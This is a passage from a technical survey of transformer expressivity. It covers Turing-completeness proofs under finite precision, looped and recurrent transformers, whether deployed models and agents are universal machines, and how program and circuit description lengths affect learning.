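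Brösamle and Eckstein make this kind of separation the basis of a proof for softmax transformers with realistic rounding. They show that if the best attention score exceeds the next best by *β* among *n* tokens, replacing hard attention with softmax changes the attention weights by at most

$$2n\,e^{-\beta}$$

in total. For this to stay below 1/4, *β* has to be about 12 for a context of 16,384 tokens and about 90 for one of 10<sup>38</sup>.

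To keep the scores well apart, their network stores everything as −1, 0 or 1 and writes positions in binary, with one entry per bit. After each attention step, a feedforward step moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, so small errors from softmax and rounding can't build up. This cleaning step would take far more resources in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, where the number of distinct fractions grows with the context.

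The network makes up for its low precision with more layers. As in earlier proofs, most written tokens each record one step of the Turing machine. Every so often, the network also writes out the head positions in binary. To find a head's current position, it starts from the last one written out and adds the later moves, one per layer. It then uses binary search to find the last symbol written at that position, which takes one layer per bit of the position. Positions need about 20 bits for a computation of a million steps and about 30 for a billion.

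The network's depth and width both grow with the logarithm of *t̂*, the largest number of steps it has to handle. The number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps the machine actually takes. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for this construction up to contexts of around 10<sup>38</sup> tokens. The limit presumably arises because attention spread evenly over that many tokens would give each a weight of about 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is roughly the format's smallest positive normal number.

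In a second version of the proof, the model from time to time writes a summary of the machine's state, head positions and tape contents, then continues from that summary alone. The context only needs to be as long as the memory in use, and the depth and width grow with the logarithm of that memory. Unlike Li and Wang's transformer, this model doesn't have to cycle through its whole memory to move a head, so the total number of tokens stays proportional to the running time.

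### What each proof lets grow

The next table compares the proofs for a Turing machine that takes *t* steps and uses *s* cells. It draws mostly on a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein and leaves out constant factors. Where layers, width, precision or parameters grow, they depend on the largest *t* or *s* the network must handle.

| Proof | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Parameters | Tokens written | Window | Attention |
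|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | fixed | log *t* | fixed | *t* | *t* | hard |
| Li and colleagues | fixed | log *t* | fixed | *t* (log *t*)<sup>2</sup> | *t* log *t* | *t* log *t* | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | fixed | *t* | fixed | exponential in *t* | exponential in *t* | softmax |
| Li and Wang | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed, but the position encoding changes | *t* × *s* | *s* | hard |
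| Brösamle and Eckstein | log *t* | log *t* | log log *t* | (log *t*)<sup>3</sup> | *t* | *t* | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log *s* | log *s* | log log *s* | (log *s*)<sup>3</sup> | *t* | *s* | softmax |

The window grows in every row because the model needs a larger one to read longer inputs. Li and Wang come closest to holding everything else constant. The networks in the two rows for Brösamle and Eckstein look most like the models companies build, which have many layers and low precision, but each larger time or memory bound requires a larger network. Whether any of these results makes a particular deployed model universal is a separate dispute.

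### Millions of steps on Sudokus

Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiment, in which two extra layers helped but 32-bit precision did not, also included models that write summaries. They trained these models on the steps of a standard search algorithm, which fills in cells until it reaches a contradiction, then backtracks. Each segment had 512 tokens of search, followed by a summary of the solver's state.

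Six layers were mostly enough for these models, but models of the same size without summaries failed on long searches. A larger model with 12 layers, trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens without summaries, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which each required one to nine million tokens. The 92 solved puzzles alone took at least 92 million tokens, so the model made at most about one fatal error per ten million tokens.

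This experiment is good evidence that training can find a step accurate enough to repeat millions of times. Easy and hard Sudokus require the same amount of memory, which probably explains why the model could handle searches far longer than any in its training data. But the training data spelled out every step of the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would find such an algorithm from puzzles and solutions alone.

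### Looping layers instead of writing tokens

A looped model gains depth without writing out reasoning steps. It applies the same block of layers to its internal values several times before it produces a token. Unrolling the loop gives an ordinary deep network in which the repeated blocks have identical weights.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. With *r* repetitions the depth is 4 + 4*r*, so 32 repetitions give these eight layers a depth of 132. Each repetition passes 5,280 numbers per position to the next, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits each, whereas a written token from the model's vocabulary carries 16 bits.

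During training, the number of repetitions varied at random around an average of 32, so that users could choose a different number later. More repetitions improved results on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to about the amount of computation used by a 50-billion-parameter model. Results on easy questions stopped improving after fewer repetitions than results on school mathematics problems.

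If the number of repetitions is fixed, one pass of a looped model is still a circuit of constant depth, and the family it defines has the same TC0 limit as any other transformer with a fixed number of layers. A looped model can exceed this limit only if the number of repetitions grows with the input length. The tournament method for tracking cups suits a loop because each round applies the same operation to a shorter list.

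Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two larger looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight repetitions but reduced this to four because training became unstable. The smaller model scored 82.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.4%, below Qwen3-4B's 73.2%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of looping, since the models had different training data.

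Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on small models. Looping did not help them memorise made-up biographies: with or without it, they stored about 2 bits per parameter. It helped a great deal with nested arithmetic expressions that the model had to evaluate in a single pass, working modulo 23. The next table gives accuracy on expressions with up to 24 operations:

| Network | Layers with their own weights | Layers applied | Accuracy |
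|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 11.0% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 34.8% |
| 2 layers, looped 6 times | 2 | 12 | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, looped 4 times | 3 | 12 | 92.2% |

An ordinary 12-layer network could compute everything these looped networks compute by learning several copies of the same weights, but the same amount of training didn't produce as good a solution. Sharing weights therefore seems to make repeated procedures easier to learn, at least on this task, even though the network can represent fewer functions.

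Looping helps less on ordinary text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained models that ran a block one, two, four or eight times and compared how well they predicted new text. Running a block *r* times helped about as much as having *r*<sup>0.46</sup> separate blocks, which is 1.9 blocks for four repetitions and 2.6 for eight. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

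### How long trained loops can run

A loop can in principle run for as long as the user wants, but Ouro did worse when it ran much longer than in training. The next table shows accuracy by number of repetitions for the 1.4-billion-parameter base model on MMLU, and for the version of the 2.6-billion-parameter model that also writes a chain of thought on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science problems:

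| Repetitions | MMLU, 1.4 billion | OlympiadBench, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| 4 (as in training) | 67.5% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.3% |

The decline is much steeper on OlympiadBench, perhaps because the model writes long answers there and small errors in many tokens add up.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar failure, "latent overthinking", in which later repetitions overwrite correct intermediate results or finished solutions. To prevent this, Liu adds a running summary of earlier states and a learned rule for how much of each update to accept. With these additions, a model with 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and continued to improve beyond 20,000 effective steps. Long loops are therefore trainable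 for at least one task, though a Sudoku has a fixed size and a single answer for the loop to converge on.

Many looped models are also designed so that their internal values converge to a stable state. Geiping and colleagues chose their architecture partly so that the values would reach the same state from any random starting point. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, uses convergence to train and run models of up to 1.6 billion parameters with fewer resources, because the path to a stable state matters less the closer the model gets to it. However, once the values stop changing, further repetitions compute nothing new. A loop that always converges after a few dozen repetitions therefore could not simulate a Turing machine for a million steps, regardless of what has been proved about loops in general.

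Looping also lets a model use different amounts of computation on different inputs, which an ordinary forward pass cannot do. Ouro has a small extra component that estimates after each repetition whether to stop. Zhu and colleagues trained this component to continue only when another repetition would noticeably improve the prediction. With an average of 2.5 repetitions, the smaller model still reached about 66% on MMLU. The maximum number of repetitions is fixed, so stopping early saves time on easy inputs but does not remove the limit on hard ones.

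*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes also carrying the internal state from one token to the next. After *t* tokens, the state would have passed through *t* times as many layers as in one pass, and intermediate results would not have to be compressed into tokens. Depth would grow with each prompt token too, whereas an ordinary transformer gains no depth from a longer prompt. Zhang presents this as a design and says that it has yet to be shown to improve reasoning.

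At least one very large model uses looping. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that runs a block of its layers twice, in November 2026. Z.ai compares it to models with two to three trillion parameters but published no benchmark scores with the announcement. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses unconfirmed rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a looped transformer. Running a block twice adds only a fixed number of layers, so GLM-5.4 still depends on written tokens for computations much longer than those layers allow.

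## Whether a deployed model is a universal machine

A deployed language model uses the same weights, number format and maximum context window for every input. Most of the proofs above instead let the context window, precision or network size grow with the computation. Cui and colleagues call a single deployed model a fixed system and a series of growing models a scaling family. They argue that proofs about scaling families don't show that any deployed model is Turing-complete.

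The argument follows from the definition of Turing-completeness, which requires a single member of the class to handle inputs of every length. A scaling family has a different member for each length, as a circuit family does. Savage proved in 1972 that circuits of about *T*(*n*)<sup>2</sup> gates can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in *T*(*n*) steps, but this doesn't make any single circuit universal. Scaling proofs still show how large a context window or how much precision a task needs.

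All the scaling proofs in their survey let the context window grow, and only two keep the numerical precision constant. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed one transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They concede that real transformers have a bounded context window and call this a limitation of research on the subject.

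### What the software around the model contributes

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a triple (*T*, *D*, *C*). The transformer *T* turns a window of *N* tokens into probabilities for the next token, and the decoding rule *D* picks a token from these. The context manager *C*, the surrounding software, stores the text, selects the tokens the model reads at each step and determines where the new token goes.

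If *C* could run Python code, the system would be Turing-complete even with a useless transformer. Cui and colleagues therefore allow *C* only simple storage, such as a queue of tokens, and fixed local operations, such as moving the window forward by one token.

Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can replace older text with a summary. Suppose a system reads a long input this way and never returns to the text it has summarised. Everything it retains then has to fit into its window of *N* tokens. For Llama 3 with a window of 8,192 tokens, that allows fewer than 2<sup>139,264</sup> possible contents. The system is therefore a finite automaton, like a recurrent network with finite precision, and can't recognise palindromes of every length. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the window, so a longer window can still help a great deal in practice.

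Another method moves the window along the input one token at a time, appending a new token to the end of the text and dropping the oldest at each step, so the text always stays as long as the input. A Turing machine can simulate this with memory proportional to the input length, *n*. The system can recognise palindromes, but it isn't universal. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the text can take at most *V*<sup>*n*</sup> forms, so a run that lasts longer than *V*<sup>*n*</sup> steps must have repeated itself and will never stop. We can therefore decide whether any run halts, and no method can do this for every run of a universal machine.

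The text can grow if the model sometimes appends two tokens in one step, and this small change is enough for universality.

| Context manager | Memory | Computational power |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises old text | constant | at most a finite automaton |
| Appends one token per step | proportional to the input | a Turing machine with linear memory |
| Appends one or two tokens per step | unlimited | a Turing machine |
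| Reads and writes external memory | unlimited | a Turing machine |

### Language models as processors

The result for two tokens comes from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They converted a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules. Each rule matches two neighbouring symbols and appends one symbol, except for 16 rules that append two. They put all the rules into one prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, turned off random sampling and tested each rule. The model applied every rule correctly. Since simulating the machine requires no other rules, this shows that the model can run any program, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

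The simulation is extremely slow. With *n* symbols in memory, moving the Turing machine's head one cell left takes 2*n* model calls, and moving it one cell right takes at least *n*(*n* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 3*n*. With 1,000 symbols, a move left takes 2,000 calls and a move right takes at least 998 million.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) had earlier connected the model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory. Each prompt represented one state of the same Turing machine. A short program fetched the current prompt, inserted the symbol under the head, ran the model and stored the result. The model passed all 29 test cases, though some other models failed. Its behaviour was brittle, and the prompts used only if-then instructions because it couldn't reliably follow if-then-else. The surrounding program also updated the head position and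 looked up the symbols, which the 2024 paper counts as a weakness of the earlier result.

Both experiments show little about the models themselves. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model, which looks up the next symbol in a table from the previous three, can run any Turing machine with the same decoding method. In the Gemini experiment, a table of 2,027 lines could replace the model. The universality comes from the loop and the growing memory, while the model acts as the processor.

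Later work explicitly separates the model from its memory. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the model as a pure function that operates on a separate memory. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) stores a Turing machine's tape in external memory as addressed blocks, and its proof requires that memory to grow with the input.

### Why a fixed transformer cannot do all arithmetic

A transformer can fail to be a universal machine even without a limit on its context window. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that no softmax transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and rotary position encoding can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it can read a text of any length and write as many reasoning tokens as it needs. Rotary position encoding is a common method that represents the distance between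 two tokens by angles.

The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... shows why. Every extra "+1" changes the answer, but in a long enough sum the network can't register a certain number of extra copies:

1. With finite precision, the angles repeat after a fixed number of positions. The proof adds enough copies of "+1" to shift the later text by a whole number of these periods.
2. Each added token then has many earlier duplicates, with the same internal values and the same position code. If numbers have *q* decimal places, a long enough sum contains more than 10<sup>2*q*</sup> of them.
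3. If the exponential that softmax computes for an added token rounds to zero, that token has no effect.
4. Otherwise the exponential is at least 10<sup>−*q*</sup>, so the duplicates together exceed 10<sup>*q*</sup>, the largest number in the format. The total then counts as infinite, and dividing by it gives every token a weight of zero.

In both cases the attention step gives the same result with and without the extra copies. The same argument applies to each layer in turn and to every token the network writes afterwards, so the network writes the same reasoning and answer for two sums with different values.

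With three decimal places and 32 layers, this proof may need about 200 billion copies of "+1", although a real network could fail much sooner. The details would also differ on real hardware, because ordinary floating-point totals stop increasing long before they overflow. The theorem rules out a universal transformer of this kind, but it doesn't give the length at which a real model fails.

For unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues prove a different limit. If someone changes one token of an *n*-token text, other than the last, the output scores of a transformer with *L* layers change by at most

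$$K\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where *K* depends only on the network. In the first layer, softmax gives each token at most a share of attention proportional to 1/*n*. Later layers also receive the changed token's influence through the tokens in between, and each of them adds a factor of ln *n*. In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the answer however long the expression is. A fixed transformer therefore can't solve arithmetic at every length if its chosen token must always beat the runner-up by a fixed margin.

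This bound is informative only for shallow networks. With two layers and a million tokens, the fraction is about 0.000014. With 32 layers, the fraction rises until the text reaches 29 trillion tokens and falls below 1 only at around 10<sup>68</sup> tokens. The bound also doesn't apply to finite precision or to the hard attention used by Pérez and colleagues. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether transformers with unlimited precision are Turing-complete if the margin can shrink.

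### Why this does not contradict the constant-size proof

Li and Wang proved that transformers with a constant number of bits are Turing-complete, which looks like the opposite conclusion. The two proofs make different assumptions:

| | Li and Wang | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | hard | softmax with rounding |
| Position encoding | marks the oldest token in the window, so it changes with the window length | the same periodic encoding at every length |
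| Window | as long as the computation's memory requires | the whole text, without limit |

The position encoding seems to matter more than the type of attention. With finite precision, softmax can behave exactly like hard attention because small exponentials round to zero, an effect Qiao and colleagues use in another proof. But a periodic encoding can't uniquely identify the oldest token in an arbitrarily long window, because the encoding eventually repeats.

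Li and Wang avoid this by giving each window length its own encoding. Their transformer therefore changes with the window length, and Cui and colleagues classify the result as one about a scaling family.

### Agents with memory and tools

Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent can be Turing-complete even if its transformers have fixed precision. Their agent stores a Turing machine's tape as text, with the current state written next to the head. At each step, one transformer reads the whole memory, but only to detect whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, a search tool extracts the few symbols around the head, a second transformer computes their replacement from those symbols alone, and another tool writes it back. The tools are simple text operations that don't depend on which Turing machine the agent simulates. Neither transformer has to carry out a long calculation by itself,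 so the impossibility result doesn't apply to the agent.

One experiment compared an agent that calls a model repeatedly with a single model on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The agent used one model call to choose the next operation and another to calculate it, then replaced that part of the expression with the result. The single model had to answer in one response without tools. With 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher than the single model's by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better or did worse, because a mistake in any call makes the final answer wrong.

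For GLM4.5-air, the detailed results over all lengths were:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Errors in mathematics | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or badly formatted answers | 11 | 90 |

The agent had a much larger token budget than the single model. It could use 512 tokens in each of about 60 calls on the longest expressions, while a single response could have at most 1,024. The single model rarely ran out of tokens, so the limit probably explains little of the gap for GLM4.5-air. The results suggest that short, separate steps make long calculations more reliable. They don't test the impossibility theorem, which concerns far longer inputs.

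### Weights as advice

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proposes describing a trained model's output as a P/poly-computable distribution, which is a probability distribution over texts for which polynomial-size circuits can compute the probability of each next bit. With roughly one hundred layers, a frontier model is too shallow for general polynomial-time computation, but Fortnow argues that written reasoning and code execution supply the missing depth.

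The circuits in P/poly need not be uniform. An equivalent definition uses a single program that receives an extra string, called advice, for each input length. Fortnow compares a model's weights to this advice because the weights contain the results of months of training that nobody could repeat for every query. Frontier models have about a trillion weights and a context window of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the input length.

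P/poly is a class for families of circuits, and Fortnow acknowledges that non-uniformity needs care at a fixed length, so applying the description to a single model is an idealisation. It still leads to a theorem that bears on program priors. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-size circuit can distinguish from coin flips. Fortnow proves that any P/poly-computable distribution that fits such strings at least as well as uniform guessing does must be almost identical to uniform guessing.

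If a 256-bit seed determines a million bits of output, a short program containing the generator and the seed prints the whole string. The universal prior gives this program far more weight than the alternatives that print the string bit by bit, so Solomonoff induction would predict nearly all the rest after a relatively short stretch. Assuming secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe, a model within Fortnow's limits would treat the same string as noise.

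### A laptop is finite too

A laptop isn't universal by the standard for fixed systems either. One with 16 GB of memory holds 1.28 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits, about as many as the weights of Llama 3 8B at 16 bits each. It is a finite automaton, and for any fixed running time an enormous circuit could replace it. Yet programs are clearly the right way to describe what a laptop does. A spreadsheet's source code explains its behaviour far better than a list of memory states. This is a serious objection to treating networks as circuits, and pointing out that networks are finite isn't enough to answer it.

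Whether a deployed model is a universal machine depends partly on what happens when its memory grows. Many laptop programs can handle larger inputs unchanged if the laptop is given more memory or disk space, so it is reasonable to imagine the laptop with an unlimited tape. The same idealisation fails for a transformer on its own. Qiao and colleagues give the transformer an unlimited context window while keeping its weights and precision the same, and it still can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length. The idealisation does work for an agent that updates its external memory one small piece at a time.

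Another reply is that programs are useful when running time and memory are large compared with description length. The next table gives rough numbers for testing this. The laptop runs a 1 MB program for an hour at 10 billion operations per second. The network is Llama 3 8B, and the hypothetical agent run uses it to write 10 million tokens and fill a terabyte of files. For the network, an operation is one multiply-add, and memory in a single pass is the values one layer sends to the next.

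| System | Description in bits | Operations per bit | Memory per bit | Times each part runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop program, one hour | 8 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 4.5 million | 16,000 | about 140 million |
| One pass, one token | 1.28 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.06 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| One pass, full window | 1.28 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 500 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Agent run with files | 1.28 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about 600,000 | about 60 | 10 million |

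The reply works well for a single token, because the network uses each weight only once. But operations per bit are an unreliable guide. The network's figure rises to 500 for a full window, and the laptop's would fall to about 450 if its description included a 10 GB operating system.

The last column shows a clearer difference. In a pass over a full window, the 8,192 copies of a layer run in parallel, so the pass applies each layer's weights only once in sequence. The laptop's program consists largely of loops, and its average instruction runs about 140 million times, often on the results of earlier rounds. The reply therefore holds better for sequential repetition than for the total amount of work. A single pass can't run a loop for as long as the input requires, which is one of the main things a program can express and a circuit can't.

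By the same measure, the agent run looks much more like the laptop. Code execution makes it more similar still, since a 10 kB script that loops for an hour performs about 450 million operations per bit of its length. A long-running agent with files and a code interpreter is therefore a general-purpose computer in the same practical sense as a laptop, and it makes sense to describe its behavior in terms of programs.

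The weights still specify only what happens in one pass. A laptop's processor also acts as a bounded circuit in each clock cycle, but it is generic, and nearly everything particular to a task is in the software stored in memory. A language model's weights, by contrast, contain most of what it has learned, and its files and prompts add only what a particular run needs.

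## What the same function costs as a program and as a circuit

A loop lets a short program specify a long computation, while a circuit's description has to list separate gates for every repetition. A function can therefore have a short description as a program and a very long one as a circuit. Anyone who argues from a preference for short descriptions has to specify which language the descriptions are written in.

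### Unrolling a loop

A rule that needs 1,000 gates, such as one that computes the next state of a small machine from its current state, can be described by listing its gates. For each gate, two bits give the type (AND, OR or NOT), and two ten-bit addresses identify the gates that supply its inputs. That makes 22 bits per gate and about 22,000 bits for the whole rule. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) uses this encoding with a prefix that adds about one bit per gate.

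Now apply the rule 1,000 times, each time to the previous result. A program needs the same 22,000 bits, a fixed amount of code to run the loop, and about ten bits for the number 1,000. The unrolled circuit has a million gates. Each address now takes 20 bits, so a gate takes 42 bits and the whole description 42 million. The next table leaves out the fixed code for the loop:

| Repetitions | Program, in bits | Gates in the circuit | Bits per gate | Circuit, in bits |
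|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 22,000 |
| 32 | 22,005 | 32,000 | 32 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 22,010 | 1 million | 42 | 42 million |
| 1 million | 22,020 | 1 billion | 62 | 62 billion |

Under a length-based prior, going from one repetition to 1,000 divides the program's probability by about 1,000 and the circuit's by about 2<sup>42 million</sup>.

Using 11-bit relative addresses would reduce the total to about 24 million bits, since most gates in the unrolled circuit take their inputs from the same copy of the rule or the one before. Saving much more would require an instruction such as "copy the last block 999 times", which would make the encoding a programming language.

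The unrolled circuit may also be much larger than necessary. If the rule adds 3 to a number, unrolling 1,000 repetitions produces 1,000 adders, but a single adder can add 3,000. For most functions nobody knows the size of the smallest circuit, but parity is an exception. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, cite a proof by Kombarov that the smallest parity circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates are trees of *n* − 1 two-bit blocks, like the tournament.

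Parity therefore allows a fair comparison. In the encodings of Pinon and colleagues, the six-rule Turing machine for parity takes 108 bits and works for inputs of any length. The tournament circuit takes 548 bits for eight-bit inputs, about 148,000 for 1,024-bit inputs and about 245 million for million-bit inputs.

### From running time to circuit size

Any Turing machine's run can be unrolled in a similar way. The run forms a grid with one row for each step and one column for each tape cell. Each entry depends on only three neighbouring entries in the row above, so a small block of gates can compute it. A run of *T* steps reaches at most about *T* cells beyond the input, so the circuit needs about *T*<sup>2</sup> blocks, which is Savage's 1972 bound.

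Most of these blocks only copy a symbol, because the machine changes at most one cell per step. The circuit needs them anyway, since the head's position can depend on the input while the wiring can't. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, got around this with oblivious machines, whose heads follow the same schedule whatever the input. They proved that an oblivious machine with two tapes can reproduce *T* steps of an ordinary machine in about *T* log *T* steps. As lecture notes from the University of Washington explain, the schedule shows in advance which cells can change at each step, so the circuit needs only a fixed number of gates per step. This gives

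$$\text{circuit size} = O(T \log T)$$

For a million steps, *T*<sup>2</sup> is a trillion and *T* log *T* is about 20 million. The circuit's depth is proportional to *T*, so this construction doesn't fit a long computation into a network with few layers.

Pinon and colleagues use a refinement by Schnorr that also counts the machine's rules. A machine with *r* rules that runs for *t* steps becomes a circuit of at most α*rt* log *t* gates, where α depends only on the number of tapes and the alphabet. A longer program has more rules, so this bound grows with the product of program length and running time. Measuring a function by its circuit size therefore penalizes running time as well as program length, except where a faster method or a smaller circuit exists.

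### Milder charges for time

In 1984, Leonid Levin proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length and running time of the programs that produce it. His measure, Kt, is the smallest value of ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> *t* over all such programs, where ℓ is a program's length in bits and *t* is its running time. The speed prior *S*<sub>Kt</sub> described earlier expresses the same penalty for running time as a probability.

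Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, each program of length ℓ ≤ *i* gets 2<sup>*i* − ℓ</sup> steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps. The prior gives phase *i* a weight of 2<sup>−*i*</sup> and discounts each program again by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a program that runs for *t* steps gets a weight of 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>/*t*, so the prior counts length twice and the logarithm of time once.

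The logarithmic penalty for running time is small. If a program takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps to print *n* symbols, the penalty is only 3 log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, or about 60 bits for a million symbols. A predictor based on *S*<sub>Kt</sub> therefore still learns long loops easily, and Filan and colleagues could prove that it makes at most about log *n* errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time.

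Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, study a much heavier charge. Their measure KT is the smallest value of ℓ + *t*, where *t* is the time the program needs to work out any single bit of the object. If the object is the table of all a function's answers, *t* is the time to evaluate the function on one input. The next table applies each measure to the program that repeats the 1,000-gate rule 1,000 times, counting one step per gate:

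| Measure | Formula | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | ℓ | 22,010 |
| Levin's Kt | ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> *t* | 22,030 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> *t* | 44,040 |
| KT | ℓ + *t* | 1.02 million |
| Unrolled circuit | 42 bits per gate | 42 million |

Doubling the number of repetitions would add two bits to the second row and more than double the last.

Allender and colleagues prove that KT and circuit size are polynomially related. A program can contain the description of a circuit and evaluate it gate by gate, and a circuit can unroll a universal machine with the program built in. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, circuit size is at most the fourth power of KT, and KT is at most the square of circuit size. These bounds are loose enough that a KT of 1,000 is compatible with a circuit of a trillion connections. The theorem therefore shows that a function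 with a small KT has a circuit of moderate size, but we can't use it to rank two functions whose circuits differ in size by a factor of ten.

The relation also requires a suitable definition of size. A circuit that always outputs 0 needs almost no gates, but a program for a string of *n* zeros has to specify *n*, which usually takes about log *n* bits. *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size*, by Allender and van Melkebeek, resolves this apparent contradiction by counting a circuit's inputs as part of its size.

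Allender and colleagues show that measures giving less weight to running time correspond to the size of circuits with more powerful gates. An ordinary gate does a small, fixed amount of work, so a long computation needs many of them. Levin's Kt roughly matches the size of circuits that can also use gates for a problem that is complete for exponential time. For plain Kolmogorov complexity, the extra gates have to solve the halting problem.

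When a computation is short, its circuit description is not much longer than its program. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, suggests that choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data works less well than choosing the shortest program roughly when the running time is much larger than the description length. The program for the repeated rule is 22,010 bits long and runs for a million steps, or about 45 steps per bit. At 42 bits per step, the circuit description is about 1,900 times as long as the program. With a single repetition, the program runs for fewer steps than it has bits, and the two descriptions are about the same length.

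This comparison requires the shortest program, which can be hard to find. A language model uses each weight once to process a token, so one pass appears to take few steps per bit. But if several layers store copies of the same rule, a program that stores the rule once and applies it in a loop would be a shorter description of the model.

### How many examples each language needs

A learner that favors short descriptions needs fewer examples when the true function has a short description. Pinon and colleagues work out how much it matters whether the descriptions are programs or circuits. In their setup, an unknown function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of *n* bits. The learner is given the function's values on randomly drawn strings and picks the shortest description that fits them all, a method known as minimum description length. It succeeds if the description it picks is right on at least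 a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

A counting argument shows how many examples are enough. If the true function has a description of *L* bits, the learner never picks anything longer, and there are fewer than 2<sup>*L* + 1</sup> descriptions of that length or less. A description that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. Adding these probabilities over all the short descriptions gives a total of at most δ once

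$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + (L+1)\ln 2\right]$$

Suppose we want the learner to reach 90% accuracy with 99% probability. If parity is written as a 108-bit Turing machine, about 800 examples are enough, whatever the length of the strings. If it is written as the tournament circuit on 1,024 bits, the formula gives about a million.

The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but a learner may need fewer. Pinon and colleagues therefore use two comparisons. For each learning problem, they divide the number of examples needed by the learner using the worse language by the number needed by the learner using the better one. The gain is the largest such ratio over all problems whose function has a description of polynomial length in the better language. The provable gain divides instead by the number of examples the formula guarantees is enough for the better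 learner. Since that learner may need fewer, the provable gain can't be larger than the gain, apart from rounding.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits over programs | provable gain at most a constant |
| Programs over circuits, no time limit | gain at least of order 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* |
| Programs limited to about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps over circuits | gain at least of order *n*<sup>1 − γ</sup> for every γ > 0 (if *c* > 1) |
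| The same | provable gain at most of order *n*<sup>*c*</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *n* |

The first result holds because a program can consist of a circuit's description and a fixed interpreter that evaluates circuits. A function's shortest program is therefore at most as long as its circuit description plus the interpreter. This does not determine whether the circuit learner sometimes does much better than its guarantee.

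The exponential gain relies on an extremely slow program. For each function on *n* bits, in a fixed order, the program finds the shortest circuit description that approximates it. It stops at the first function whose shortest description is nearly as long as a table of all the function's values, and returns that function's value on its input. The program's text is the same for every *n*, so the program learner needs only a fixed number of examples, while the circuit learner needs exponentially many. But there are 2<sup>256</sup> functions on just eight bits, so the gain has little practical value.

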